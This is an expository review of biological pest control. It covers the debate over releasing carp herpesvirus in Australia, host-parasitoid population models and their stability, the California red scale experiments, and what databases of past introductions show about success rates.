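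A laboratory experiment found that a change in temperature could reactivate the virus, but the experiment was short and used only young fish. Evidence from Japan casts doubt on whether reactivation would kill many carp. The virus killed many carp in Lake Biwa in 2004, and infection has since remained widespread in Japanese rivers without obvious outbreaks. The virus may be able to persist for years without killing enough carp to control their numbers.

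In a survey of Lake Biwa, mature carp were often infected, while immature ones rarely were. Boutier and colleagues suggest that most carp catch the virus as adults, when they are better able to survive it. That would undermine the model's prediction that the virus keeps killing young fish. But the survey could have missed infected young carp if they died quickly.

Few outbreaks have been confirmed in wild carp elsewhere, and most had little or no detectable long-term effect on carp numbers. FRDC replies that these outbreaks were accidental, that few sites had carp counts from before the virus arrived, and that a planned release would have more effect. Careful planning could well make the first die-off larger, but it is less clear why planning would make the virus more deadly ten years later, once most adults had survived an infection.

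Warm water may also protect carp. Infected fish seek it out, and in one laboratory study every fish that moved to warmer water soon controlled the infection, while fish kept at temperatures that suited the virus died. The virus stops multiplying above 30°C. Fish farmers have used this to immunise carp, exposing them to sick fish for three to five days at 22 to 23°C and then keeping them at about 30°C for 25 to 30 days. Warm shallows in a river could have a similar effect. In its model, FRDC assumes that the virus does not spread outside the range of 16 to 28°C, but it has only medium confidence in that assumption and warns that infections without disease could leave carp immune.

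### Resistance and goldfish hybrids

Rabbits became much more resistant to myxoma virus within a decade of its release, and carp could likewise become more resistant to the herpesvirus. According to *Cyprinid herpesvirus 3 and its evolutionary future as a biological control agent*, one benefit of a release would be the chance to study how the virus and carp evolve together. Boutier and colleagues object to treating an irreversible release as an exciting natural experiment.

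FRDC's researchers found none of the known gene variants for resistance in Australian carp, but their search was only exploratory. In earlier laboratory tests, the death rate among some Australian carp was only 40%. An outbreak in Japan also had little effect on the Eurasian lineages that most Australian carp descend from. These results suggest that many carp could survive the virus, though a low death rate in one test does not prove that the survivors would pass on their resistance.

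Carp-goldfish hybrids are a further problem because they can catch the virus but seldom become seriously ill. They could multiply as ordinary carp die, and could spread resistance by breeding with carp. Researchers don't yet know how well the hybrids would compete in the wild.

Supporters do not expect the virus to eradicate carp. McColl, Sunarto and Neave (2018), in *Biocontrol of Carp*, cite the two rabbit viruses as examples of successful control without eradication. FRDC hopes for 5 to 10 years of lower carp numbers, during which people could restore habitats and develop other control methods. This goal is reasonable, but the benefit would be brief unless governments also paid for the restoration.

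### Tests on other species

CSIRO exposed 22 other species to the virus and concluded that it neither infected nor harmed any of them. Boutier and colleagues dispute this because, in some groups, significantly more exposed fish died than unexposed fish. They name silver perch, a native species, as one the virus may have killed. CSIRO's researchers had looked for signs of active virus in the dead fish and found none. Boutier and colleagues reply that the test may have failed, or that the virus may have killed the fish without multiplying.

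Researchers later retested silver perch and Murray cod and found no infection. This makes harm less likely, but only a careful comparison of death rates can rule out the possibility that the virus kills fish without multiplying in them. The researchers also planned to retest rainbow trout, but a problem with the water killed many of the fish before the experiment began.

A recent outbreak in Malaysia adds to the uncertainty. In April 2026, Sabah's state government blamed the virus for killing large numbers of pelian, a native river fish, since August 2025. The Straits Times' *Sabah bans export and import of some local freshwater fish, including koi* reports that a government laboratory confirmed the virus as the main cause. If that is correct, the virus can kill more than common carp and their hybrids. But the evidence so far is an official statement rather than a controlled experiment, and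 pelian belong to the carp family, which has no native species in Australia.

The virus could also evolve to infect new hosts. Herpesviruses usually stay with one host or its close relatives, but they have switched several times in their history. *Metagenomic sequencing reveals a lack of virus exchange between native and invasive freshwater fish across the Murray–Darling Basin, Australia* found no sign that the two groups had been sharing viruses. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what a new virus would do after spreading through hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carp.

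### Dead carp, oxygen and drinking water

Rotting carp use up oxygen and can suffocate other fish. FRDC's researchers used the number of dead carp predicted by the virus model to estimate the effect on water quality. They expected no serious harm in flowing water with less than about 300 kilograms of carp per hectare. Above that density, in still or slow water, oxygen could run low and harmful algae could bloom.

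Standard treatment could keep drinking water safe at typical carp densities. At densities near the highest found in Australia, treatment plants would need to add powdered activated carbon, which they already use against tastes and smells from algae. At about 2,000 kilograms per hectare, treatment would no longer work. Few places have that many carp, but wind or currents could pile up carcasses beside a water intake.

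The virus should reduce carp most in fairly dry years, when they crowd together and breed less. But the carcasses would then be concentrated in less water. FRDC recommends releasing the virus in a year of moderate flow that follows several years of low carp numbers.

During droughts, some northern rivers shrink to isolated pools where threatened species survive. The water in these pools is often already poor, and many are too remote for crews to clear dead carp from them easily. Limiting the release to southern rivers would reduce the danger, but infected carp or people could still carry the virus north. The water models also did not include the combined effect of several die-offs along the same river.

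Waterbirds that feed young carp to their chicks could run short of food, and carp carcasses in warm, still water could set off botulism, a form of bacterial poisoning, among birds. Australia has only one recorded botulism outbreak after a freshwater fish kill, but the virus could cause much larger fish kills than any before.

### The cost of clean-up

FRDC estimated that releasing the virus in the Murray and Murrumbidgee, which hold more than 30% of Australia's carp, would cost about $190 million over three years. Releasing it in a smaller stretch of the middle Murray would cost about $14 million. Both figures use 2019 prices and assume average water levels and a 60% death rate. They cover planning, release and removal of carcasses from riskier places, but not the heavy fishing beforehand. FRDC gives no national total.

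The benefits are even harder to value. Irrigators and water authorities did not report carp as a major financial threat, so most of the benefit would be to wildlife and recreation. FRDC estimated the value of native fish recovery from what households said they would pay, and its estimates ranged from $24,372 to almost $2.1 billion. That range is far too wide to show whether a release would be worth the money.

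### Fish farming and trade

Carp are a pest in Australia but a major food fish elsewhere. In 2010, Michel and colleagues put world production at 2.9 million tonnes a year. McColl and colleagues suggest that the fish's different status in Australia may explain many of the misconceptions about the Australian proposal, since most countries want to protect carp from the virus.

The virus is already widespread abroad, so an Australian release would not expose most carp-farming countries to a new disease. A release could still harm Australian exporters. Countries must report the virus to the World Organisation for Animal Health, and FRDC warns that a release could lead to trade restrictions or damage the reputation of farmed native fish. Sabah responded to its outbreak by temporarily banning all imports and exports of fish in the carp family. Within Australia, koi keepers would have to pay for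 better protection against infection. FRDC described these effects but did not include them when it judged whether a release was feasible.

### Approvals and research in 2026

The proposal needs approval under four federal laws, which cover agricultural chemicals, biological control, biosecurity and the environment. State laws may also apply. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Carp Biological Control Program Updates* says that all of Australia's federal and state agriculture ministers will then make the final decision. The environment department will assess the effects of large numbers of dead carp, and the agriculture department has asked the pesticide regulator for advice before applying for approval. An advisory group on planning for a possible release first met in July 2026.

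After FRDC's report, a government task group identified seven areas for further research. By August 2026, work had begun on five, including tests on other species, studies of environmental effects and better models of the disease. Work on costs and on ways to combine the virus with other methods should begin in late 2026.

Researchers could reduce much of the remaining doubt before a release. They can test whether the virus harms rainbow trout or silver perch, and do a wider genetic survey for resistance in Australian carp. Blood tests could help check Boutier and colleagues' suggestion that the virus is already in Australia but has not caused a noticeable outbreak. Researchers can also compare the model with records of Japanese outbreaks. To study latent infection in adult carp under natural conditions, they would probably have to work in a country that already has the virus, because Australian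 rules confine it to secure laboratories.

Pond trials cannot show how far carp numbers would fall across the basin, how soon resistance would spread, or whether the virus would adapt over decades to another fish species. FRDC recommends close monitoring after any release and has developed genetic tests to track resistance. Monitoring could guide later releases and carcass removal, but it could not remove the virus from the rivers.

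## How an enemy can hold a pest at a low and stable density

The vedalia beetle and the cassava mealybug's parasitoid both kept their targets scarce for many years. This is surprising because, although generalists can live on other prey, we might expect any specialist efficient enough to make a pest rare to run out of food and crash. The pest would then return, perhaps in growing swings until one of them dies out. In Queensland, the cactus moth's caterpillars starved after eating most of the prickly pear, and the cactus grew back.

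### The Nicholson-Bailey model

The entomologist Alexander Nicholson and the physicist Victor Bailey published the standard model of this problem in 1935. It follows a host and a parasitoid from one generation to the next:

N(t+1) = λN(t)exp(−aP(t))

P(t+1) = cN(t)[1 − exp(−aP(t))]

N(t) is the number of hosts exposed to attack in generation t, and P(t) is the number of female parasitoids searching for them. Each host that escapes attack contributes λ hosts to the next generation. Each attacked host produces c new female parasitoids. The searching efficiency, a, is the share of the hosts' area that one parasitoid covers in her lifetime.

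The term exp(−aP) is the share of hosts that escape. It comes from assuming that parasitoids search at random and never run out of eggs, so they find some hosts several times and miss others. If a is 0.05, then 20 parasitoids make an average of one attack per host, but 37% of hosts still escape.

At equilibrium, both populations stay the same size. The host population is constant when λexp(−aP*) = 1, so P* = ln λ/a. A share 1/λ of the hosts then escapes, and the parasitoids replace themselves when P* = cN*(1 − 1/λ). If λ = 2, a = 0.05 and c = 1, then P* = 0.693/0.05, or about 13.9 parasitoids, and N* = P*/0.5, or about 27.7 hosts. Doubling the parasitoid's efficiency, a, would halve both numbers.

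The populations would stay there only if nothing ever disturbed them. The table starts with 30 hosts, about two more than the equilibrium.

| Generation | Hosts | Parasitoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 28.3 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 25.7 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 23.7 | 13.9 |
| 9 | 37.9 | 17.1 |
| 13 | 14.6 | 7.6 |
| 18 | 79.6 | 37.3 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 23.9 |

The extra hosts produce extra parasitoids, but only in the next generation, so parasitoid numbers keep rising after hosts start to fall and stay low for a while after hosts start to recover. The host population peaks at 2, then 10, then 52 above the equilibrium. By generation 22 the model has only 0.06 of a parasitoid left, which in practice means the parasitoids are extinct and the hosts can multiply freely.

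Simple host-parasitoid systems also oscillated unstably in laboratory experiments, according to UC Riverside's *Populations*, so the instability is not just an artifact of the mathematical models. Lasting control in the field therefore needs further explanation.

### Uneven attack

In nature, some hosts are easier to find than others. Ecologists often represent this by replacing exp(−aP) with (1 + aP/k)^(−k), where k describes how evenly the risk of attack is spread across hosts. The smaller k is, the more the attacks are concentrated on a few hosts. As k becomes very large, the formula approaches exp(−aP).

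With k = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, half of the hosts escape when (1 + 0.1P)^(−0.5) = 0.5. That requires 30 parasitoids, and therefore 60 hosts. If the model starts with 65 hosts, their number falls to 57.6 after five generations and rises to 61.3 after ten, so the swings are shrinking. The equilibrium is now stable, but it has more than twice as many hosts as before.

| k | Hosts at equilibrium | Parasitoids at equilibrium | Small swings |
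|---|---|---|---|
| Even risk | 27.7 | 13.9 | Grow |
| 2 | 33.1 | 16.6 | Grow |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | Neither grow nor shrink |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | Shrink |
| 0.25 | 150 | 75 | Shrink |

Uneven risk among hosts limits the damage a surge of parasitoids can do. If every host runs the same risk, doubling the parasitoids from their equilibrium number cuts the share of hosts that escape from 50% to 25%. If risk is uneven, with k = 0.5, doubling them cuts it only to 38%, because many of the extra attacks fall on hosts that other parasitoids have already found. For the same reason, keeping the pest from increasing takes more parasitoids, and more hosts to feed them.

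In Singh and Chatterjee's model (2026, *The form of density-dependence in host growth impacts parasitoid-driven host suppression*), stability depends on how much risk varies between hosts. The equilibrium is stable if the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of that risk divided by its average, is greater than 1. This is the same as k being less than 1, where k = 1/CV².

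Uneven attack raises the pest's equilibrium density much more when the pest breeds fast. If λ is 10 instead of 2, changing from even risk to k = 0.5 raises the equilibrium from 51 hosts to 1,100. Uneven attack could therefore stabilise a slow-breeding pest at an acceptable density but leave a fast-breeding one abundant.

It is harder to show that uneven attack explains real cases. Kidd and Jervis report in *Population Dynamics* that parasitism is highest where hosts are sparse as often as where they are dense, although ecologists first expected parasitoids to gather where hosts were densest. In theory, either pattern can produce stability, and so can variation unrelated to host density. But a seven-year study of two fly species found that the variation in parasitism changed greatly from year to year. Most studies measure only a single season, so they provide little evidence of whether a population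 is stable in the long term.

According to UC Riverside, a model of uneven attack, using field estimates of a and k, reproduced the winter moth's decline in Nova Scotia after the introduction of a parasitic fly. But Kidd and Jervis note doubts about whether the fly directly caused that decline. The model's fit cannot settle the question, since another cause could have produced the same decline.

### Refuges and parasitoid interference

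If a refuge keeps a fixed share μ of hosts out of reach in every generation, the share that escapes becomes μ + (1 − μ)exp(−aP). By Singh and Chatterjee's condition, the equilibrium for λ = 2 is stable when μ is between about 30% and 50%. A smaller refuge does not stop the swings. If the refuge is larger, the protected hosts alone produce more than enough young to replace the whole population, so parasitoids cannot control it. With 40% of hosts protected and the same a and c as before, the equilibrium has about 72 hosts.

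Hosts can also escape by being in a vulnerable stage when few parasitoids are present. Mills explains that this mismatch in timing makes the models more stable but increases the number of hosts. An agent that emerges in the wrong season in its new country might therefore persist for years without giving useful control.

Parasitoids may also interfere with one another when crowded. In Singh and Chatterjee's version of the model, this interference can stabilise a host with λ = 2 if each parasitoid's efficiency falls by at least about 18% whenever parasitoid numbers double. For a host with λ = 20, efficiency must fall by at least about 38%.

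Ecologists call this conflict between stability and suppression the paradox of biological control. Kidd and Jervis describe a model that avoids it by making the attack rate depend on the number of hosts per parasitoid, though ecologists disagree about how often real parasitoids behave that way.

### Life stages that cannot be attacked

Many parasitoids attack only young hosts. If adult hosts are invulnerable and long-lived, they keep producing young even when parasitoids are abundant. This makes it harder for a surge of parasitoids to eliminate the hosts, and the steady supply of young helps keep the parasitoid population from crashing.

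Murdoch, Nisbet and colleagues studied this idea in *An invulnerable age class and stability in delay-differential parasitoid-host models*, using a model with overlapping generations. They wanted to explain why California red scale, a citrus pest, remained scarce and stable when the usual explanations seemed not to apply.

Stability in the model depends on how long the parasitoid takes to develop relative to the adult host's lifespan. A slow parasitoid responds late to a rise in hosts and is still increasing when they become scarce. Slower development also raises the pest's equilibrium density. A fast-developing parasitoid can therefore improve both suppression and stability, whereas a refuge that simply protects more pests weakens suppression.

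### Patches linked by migration

A pest and its enemy can also persist across a region even if they keep dying out in individual patches, as the cactus moth and prickly pear may do in Queensland. Ecologists call a set of populations linked by migration a metapopulation.

For this to work, the populations in the patches must not all crash at the same time, and the enemy must not colonise new patches too quickly compared with the pest, or the pest will have nowhere to recover. In 1963 Pimentel and colleagues kept flies and a parasitoid wasp in small boxes connected by tubes. The two species persisted longer when there were more boxes and when it was harder for the wasps to move between them.

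Laboratory boxes represent a landscape poorly, and field evidence is scarce. One of the best-studied field examples is the Glanville fritillary, a butterfly on Finland's Åland Islands. Researchers followed about 1,700 suitable meadows and found the butterfly in several hundred of them. A specialist parasitoid made its local populations more likely to die out. This supports part of the theory, though the butterfly is not a pest under biological control.

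Migration between patches may also weaken the conflict between persistence and suppression. Mills cites a model by Kean and Barlow in which a pest divided among linked patches settled at a lower average density than in a comparable model without patches.

### How far pests fall

Ecologists measure suppression with the ratio q = N*/K, where N* is the pest's average density with the enemy present and K is its average density without the enemy. If q is 0.01, the pest has fallen to 1% of its former density.

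In 1978 Beddington, Free and Lawton calculated q for six field programmes and four laboratory systems. Kidd and Jervis put the values on the order of 0.01. They also cite the arrowhead scale in Japan, whose density fell to about a hundredth of its former level and then settled at just under a sixtieth. Because the field programmes were all regarded as successes, these figures show how much suppression is possible rather than what an average introduction achieves.

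A low q also does not guarantee economic success, because a crop that loses most of its value from a few blemishes needs stronger suppression than one that can tolerate some damage.

Competition among the pests cannot explain values this low. It can stabilise a population, but it weakens as the pests become scarcer. Singh and Chatterjee calculated how far randomly searching parasitoids could suppress a host if competition among hosts were the only stabilising influence. For slow-breeding hosts, the equilibrium became unstable if q fell below about one third. For hosts that multiply tenfold each generation, the limit was about 10% in one common model of competition and 25% in another.

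The order of attack and competition also matters for fast-breeding hosts. In the model with a 10% limit, the parasitoids attack after competition has reduced the number of hosts. The limit rises to 30% if attack and competition happen together, and to 55% if the parasitoids attack first. Singh (2023), in *Fundamental limits of parasitoid-driven host population suppression*, found that the order made no difference to the limit for slow-breeding hosts.

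All of these limits are at least ten times the typical q of the successful programmes. Either something else stabilised the pests in those programmes, such as uneven attack or an invulnerable life stage, or their populations were not stable in the models' sense.

### The challenge to local stability

Murdoch, Chesson and Chesson argued in *Biological control in theory and practice* (1985) that control could succeed even if a pest kept dying out locally, as long as it and its enemy persisted across a larger area. Growers want few pests, and pest numbers can vary greatly without ever becoming large enough to damage a crop. The paper proposed calculating the chances that either species would go extinct or that the pest would become damaging, rather than looking for a stable equilibrium.

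Mills reports that Murdoch's team found no evidence of local stability in four successful cases: the winter moth, olive scale, larch sawfly and walnut aphid. Similarly, in citrus groves that the team later studied, vedalia beetles wiped out the cottony cushion scale on individual trees, but both insects survived in the grove as a whole. When the scale broke out on a few caged trees without beetles, the researchers quickly controlled it by bringing in beetles from other trees.

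The argument met two main objections. The ecologist Andrew Taylor replied in 1990 that some of the supposed local extinctions were unproven and that others had happened in areas too small to count as separate populations. Kidd and Jervis also point out that large swings make a pest more likely to exceed the level at which it causes economic damage. That is a good reason to prefer a stable pest population, but stability is not necessary if even the peaks stay below that level.

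### The California red scale experiments

California red scale (*Aonidiella aurantii*) was hard for both sides to explain because it seemed to be both extremely scarce and locally stable. Without control, millions of the insects can infest a single citrus tree and kill the tree. Entomologists introduced about 50 species of natural enemy to California, and about eight became established. Full control followed the introduction, mainly in 1959, of the parasitoid wasp *Aphytis melinus*. In the early 1960s, DeBach and colleagues estimated that the scale's density in southern California was about 1/200 of its uncontrolled level (q = 0.005). The density then changed little for over 40 years, or about 80 scale generations.

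The bark inside the tree was an obvious possible refuge. In a California grapefruit grove, scales were about 100 times denser there than on the outside of the tree, where parasitism was higher (Murdoch, Luck and colleagues, *Regulation of an Insect Population Under Biological-Control*). But removing the scales from the refuge did not make the population outside it unstable (Murdoch, Swarbrick and colleagues, 1996, *Refuge dynamics and metapopulation dynamics*). Fewer young scales settled on the outer branches, but a larger share survived.

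The team also caged individual trees to stop insects from moving between them. If migration had been keeping the population stable, numbers in the caged trees should have swung more widely. They did not, so the cause had to lie within each tree.

Murdoch, Briggs and Swarbrick (2005), in *Host Suppression and Stability in a Parasitoid-Host System*, then tested stability by creating outbreaks on mesh-caged trees in a lemon grove near Santa Barbara. They added newly hatched scales to some of the caged trees for about three months by placing infested lemons on the twigs and moving them every other day. They compared these trees with caged and uncaged trees that received no extra scales. They ran the experiment three times with the same result, and in the third run they followed four outbreak trees for about 16 months.

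Scale numbers began to fall before the researchers stopped adding insects. Within about two months of the last addition, scale density was almost back to the level in the comparison trees. The wasp population grew roughly 100-fold, then fell rapidly once the scales became scarce. Both populations then stayed close to normal and varied little. Predators showed no matching increase.

This is strong evidence that the system is locally stable. The researchers pushed the population far from its usual density and it returned, while the cages kept out wasps from elsewhere. The experiment covered only a few trees in one grove, but the runs agreed, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

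The evidence for why the scale population is stable is less direct. Nobody can remove the adult stage from a living population, so the team built a detailed model using values measured independently of the outbreaks. The model predicted the average densities closely, though it overestimated the peak number of adult wasps. Its most important features were the scale's long-lived, invulnerable adult stage and the wasp's rapid development, which takes about a third as long as the scale's.

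Control in the model depends on those features. When the team made the wasp's development four times longer, the average scale density more than tripled and numbers swung widely. Control also failed when they cut the invulnerable adult stage to a quarter of its normal length. Halving that stage had little effect, so stability does not depend on exact values.

The red scale results show that a pest can be both very scarce and locally stable. They do not refute the 1985 argument, which Murdoch helped make, because vedalia still shows that good control does not require local stability. It is unclear which case is more common. The team reviewed 22 successes against scale insects and their relatives and found 16 that seemed to share the main features of the red scale system, but almost none had enough data to confirm that the pest was stable.

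The red scale system is also a poor guide to annual crops. The pest and its enemies often have to recolonise those fields each season and may never approach an equilibrium. Even in alfalfa, which grows for several years, regular cutting disrupts the insects. In Wisconsin alfalfa fields, the specialist wasp that attacks the pea aphid takes about twice as long as the aphid to develop and cannot control it alone. Generalist predators that move in from other habitats are essential to controlling the aphid.

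### What Mills thinks theory should explain

Mills argues that theorists have put too much effort into explaining how natural enemies persist. Their models predict that the most effective enemies are the least likely to last, yet many introduced enemies have suppressed pests for decades. Kidd and Jervis add that no biological control programme is known to have failed because an established agent later died out, which suggests that programmes rarely face the problem these theorists are trying to solve.

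Mills wants theory to explain instead why some agents establish and why only some of those reduce the pest. For establishment, he recommends borrowing from research on invasions, which covers how chance, inbreeding and the number of founders affect a small population in a new place. Establishment depends mostly on an agent's first few generations, and a model of its eventual equilibrium reveals little about them.

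To explain an agent's impact, he first asks whether the deaths it causes slow the pest's population growth, then whether the agent can multiply faster than the pest and whether it is active when the pest is vulnerable.

These questions also apply to pests that never reach an equilibrium. Mills cites models by Kidd and Amarasekare in which a parasitoid that handles each host quickly gives better control in the short term, while one that produces more offspring per host attacked gives a lower equilibrium pest density.

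Mills's proposal is useful because researchers can measure some of these traits before a release. Growth rates would be especially easy to compare, and both vedalia and *Aphytis* develop much faster than their targets. But Neuenschwander concluded in 2001 that an agent's potential growth rate had poorly predicted success against the cassava mealybug. A growth rate measured in the laboratory would not show how well the wasp finds scattered mealybugs.

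## How often introductions succeed and what predicts it

Researchers have also looked for answers to Mills's questions in the historical record. The largest record for insects is BIOCAT, a database of insects introduced since the late 19th century to control other insects. The entomologist David Greathead compiled it with his wife, Annette, and CABI later extended it to 2010. It lists 6,158 introductions of 2,384 agents against 588 pests in 148 countries. In about a third of the introductions (32.6%), the agent became established. Only 10.1% led to satisfactory control, meaning control good enough that growers needed other methods only occasionally or in small areas, if at all. But 172 of the pests, or 29.3%, came under satisfactory control in at least one place.

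### How the success rate depends on what is counted

These rates differ because people usually make many introductions against a pest, about ten on average in BIOCAT, and only one has to work. Against the rhodesgrass mealybug, a grass pest in the southern United States, entomologists introduced five species of wasp, and one of them seemed to bring it under control. That is a success rate of 20% per agent and 100% per pest. The rate per introduction is a better guide to whether a new candidate will work. The rate per pest is closer to a whole programme's chances, but it overstates them because it counts a pest as a success even if people controlled it in one country and failed to control it in ten others.

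For weeds, the main source is a world catalogue that specialists have updated since 1982. *Biological control of weeds* (Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues, 2018) analysed the fifth edition, which covers 1,555 releases of 468 agents against 175 weeds in 90 countries up to 2012. Agents established after 63.2% of these releases, almost twice the rate in BIOCAT.

The catalogue also rates each established agent's impact. A heavy impact means people no longer need other methods to control the weed, or need them much less. A medium impact reduces that need by a smaller amount, and a variable impact is heavy in some places and lower in others.

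| Share of | Insect pests: satisfactory control | Weeds: heavy impact | Weeds: medium, variable or heavy impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 10.1% | 14.5% | 32.3% |
| Established releases | 30.9% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Agent species | Not reported | 17.9% | 36.8% |
| Target species | 29.3% | Not reported | 65.7% |

The weed figures for established releases leave out 42 that were too recent to judge.

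Agents released against weeds succeed more often per release than agents released against insects because they establish more often. Once established, they did no better if success means heavy impact, which is closer than medium impact to BIOCAT's satisfactory control. Comparing 65.7% for weeds with 29.3% for insects exaggerates the difference, because the weed figure includes weeds that suffered only a medium impact in a single country.

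Some of that advantage may come from how missing results are counted. BIOCAT counts an introduction with no reported result as a failure to establish. Panta, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2024), in *Traits of insect herbivores and target weeds*, found unknown results for only 41 of 1,498 weed releases. Counting missing results as failures can lower a rate considerably. *Summary of classical biological control introductions of entomopathogens and nematodes* (2020) covers 164 programmes that used pathogens or nematodes against insects and mites. Agents established in 71% of the 119 programmes with reported results. Counting the other 45 as failures would lower the rate to about 52%.

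Counts of controlled species also vary with the definition of control. Gutierrez and colleagues cite 226 insects and 57 weeds under partial or complete control. That is more insects than in BIOCAT, but only half as many weeds as Schwarzländer and colleagues counted. In an analysis of the weed catalogue's fourth edition, 39.2% of weeds were controlled.

CABI has since corrected BIOCAT, raising the total to 6,227 introductions, but the corrected version also ends in 2010. *Biological Control of Weeds* by Winston, Day and colleagues (2020), the online edition of the weed catalogue, covers releases through 2020. The newer releases are unlikely to change the overall rates for weeds much, since people released only 42 new weed agents worldwide between 2010 and 2017.

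### What predicts success against insects

Seehausen, Afonso and colleagues (2021), in *Classical biological control against insect pests*, used BIOCAT to study 780 introductions in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, involving 416 pairs of agent and pest. They added information about each agent, pest and host plant, then tested many traits in the same statistical models to separate their effects.

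The pest's feeding habit was the most consistent predictor. Agents introduced against sap-suckers, such as the cottony cushion scale and the cassava mealybug, were more likely to establish, to reduce the pest and to control it. One proposed explanation is that the parasitoids of sap-suckers often have several generations for each generation of the pest and can attack more of its life stages. But six of the ten most often targeted insect families were sap-suckers, mainly citrus pests, so the result may partly reflect conditions in citrus groves.

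Few of the agent's own traits mattered. Predators established less often than parasitoids. A narrow diet seemed to help. Agents that fed within a single genus controlled the pest in 21% of pairs, compared with 8% for those limited to a single family and 10% for those with a broader diet. But only about 13% of the agents were in the narrowest group, and older studies may have made some agents look more specialised than they were.

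In the raw figures, agents established after 47.2% of introductions against pests of woody plants and controlled the pest after 14.2%. For pests of herbaceous plants, which include annual crops, the rates were 19.5% and 4.4%. Trees live for many years, so an agent has more time to build up numbers. But the type of plant had no significant effect in the models that accounted for other traits. Many of the woody-plant introductions were against citrus pests, which were often sap-suckers. The herbaceous figures also include 19 introductions of a predatory stink bug against the Colorado potato beetle, none of which led to establishment.

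Success was more common when the same agent was introduced repeatedly against the same pest. For pests with one generation a year, the models predict a 75% chance of establishment after about ten introductions and nearly 100% after twenty. These predictions are shaky, because only 2.6% of agent-pest pairs had more than ten introductions and only 15.4% of pests had one generation a year.

It is also unclear how far repetition itself causes success. Countries tend to copy an introduction that has already worked elsewhere. In this region, 13 countries introduced the vedalia beetle, and it completely controlled the cottony cushion scale in nine of them. More attempts also give an agent more chances to reach a suitable place. If each introduction independently had a 32% chance of establishing the agent, at least one of three would establish it 69% of the time. That is a good reason to try an agent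 in several climates, but it does not show that a fifth attempt in the same place is more likely to work than the first.

### Traits of weeds and their agents

The success of weed agents varies widely between groups, according to Schwarzländer and colleagues.

| Agents | Releases | Established | Heavy impact, among established releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetles | 696 | 66.5% | 27.7% |
| Moths and butterflies | 371 | 51.8% | 16.1% |
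| Bugs and scale insects | 185 | 69.7% | 40.8% |
| Flies | 172 | 61.6% | 7.8% |
| Fungi | 51 | 78.4% | 18.9% |

Panta and colleagues looked for traits that might explain such differences, using the same catalogue with results updated to December 2021. They found that agents with three or more generations a year established more often and were more likely to have a heavy impact. The same was true of agents that feed on the weed both as adults and as young. The next table compares how often established releases had a heavy impact.

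| More successful group | Less successful group | Ratio of heavy-impact rates |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that eat leaves, stems or roots | Agents that eat flowers, fruits or seeds | 3.5 |
| Releases against perennial weeds | Releases against annual weeds | 2.9 |
| Releases against perennial weeds | Releases against biennial weeds | 1.9 |
| Releases against water and riverside weeds | Releases against other land weeds | 1.7 |
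| Agents that feed below ground | Agents that feed above ground | 1.6 |
| Agents that feed on the outside of the plant | Agents that feed inside it | 1.3 |

Agents that eat seeds may do little harm to a weed that produces far more seeds than it needs or has a large store of them in the soil. On annual weeds, an agent may not have time to reduce seed production enough in a single season.

A trait can also help an agent establish without making it effective. Insects that feed inside the plant established more often than insects that feed on the outside, perhaps because predators and parasitoids could not reach them as easily. But once established, they were less likely to have a heavy impact.

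A few weeds and agents strongly influence these results. Water hyacinth accounts for 118 of the 243 releases against water and riverside weeds. Introduced agents have at least partly controlled all 25 targeted cacti, and excluding cacti lowers the share of weeds controlled from 65.7% to 60%. Two species, a cochineal insect and a bug that attacks giant sensitive plant, account for about half of the heavy impacts by bugs and scale insects. So the record gives good reason to use cochineal insects against cacti, but much weaker reason to expect an untested sap-sucking insect to control some other weed.

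Panta and colleagues found that all eight of the agent traits they tested were associated with impact, whereas Seehausen and colleagues found few agent traits that mattered. This may reflect a real difference between weeds and insects, but the methods also differed. Panta and colleagues tested each trait separately because they had too few cases to analyse combinations reliably. Some of their effects might therefore disappear in a combined model, as the advantage of woody plants did for Seehausen and colleagues. Both studies show that the choice of target matters as well as the choice of agent.

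### One agent or several

The evidence is mixed on how many agent species to release. Gutierrez and colleagues cite research in which releasing a single species controlled insects significantly better than releasing several, while control of weeds improved with more species. An earlier analysis of BIOCAT found that success rose with the number of agents introduced until it levelled off at 9 to 14. But Seehausen and colleagues conclude that the success rate doesn't seem to depend on the number of agent species.

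Programmes often add agents because the first ones failed. Difficult pests therefore accumulate many agents, which can make releasing several look like a cause of failure. Programmes have released 44 agents against the shrub *Lantana camara*, more than against any other weed. For insect pests, a sensible approach is to start with the most promising agent and add another only if control is inadequate. The case for several agents is stronger with weeds, because different insects can damage different parts of the same plant.

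### Predicting an agent's effect before release

Gutierrez and colleagues doubt simple rules more than Seehausen and colleagues do. They say there is little evidence that any particular trait of natural enemies consistently predicts success, and they propose simulating each candidate at its intended release site. Their models use daily weather to calculate how plants, pests and natural enemies grow, reproduce and die, so researchers can compare a pest's numbers with and without each agent.

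They tested the approach on two pests of cassava in Africa. For the mealybug, the model correctly favours the wasp *Anagyrus lopezi* over its relative *A. diversicornis*, which would not have provided adequate control alone. Entomologists released 11 species of predatory mite against the second pest, the cassava green mite, in 20 African countries between 1984 and 2001, but only three established. The most effective was *Typhlodromalus aripo*, although a comparison of potential population growth would have favoured another of the three, *Amblydromalus manihoti*. In the model, *T. aripo* succeeds because it can live on plant foods such as pollen when prey is scarce.

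The team already knew which agents had worked when it proposed these explanations, and several members had helped run the original programmes. Predictions the team published before a release would be better evidence. One candidate is its forecast that a weevil which kills whole plants would improve control of yellow starthistle, a weed in North America.

Weather is a sensible basis for such predictions. By one estimate, climate caused about 35% of failed introductions against insects and other arthropods, yet neither Seehausen and colleagues nor Panta and colleagues included it in their models. In California's hot Central Valley, a French strain of a parasitoid that attacks the walnut aphid performed poorly, but an Iranian strain of the same species gave excellent control. Lists of traits for whole species would not show that difference. Seehausen and colleagues also did not test whether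 introductions do better when the agent and pest evolved together.

### Weaknesses in the record

In both databases, the people who ran a programme often judged its success. The weed catalogue's impact ratings began as contributors' subjective assessments, which the editors reviewed for consistency. BIOCAT's curators had to turn published descriptions into simple categories, and they knew from their own fieldwork that some reports were probably too favourable. A spectacular collapse in a pest's numbers in the first few years makes a good report, but the pest may return later. Neither database's success rates account for harm to other species.

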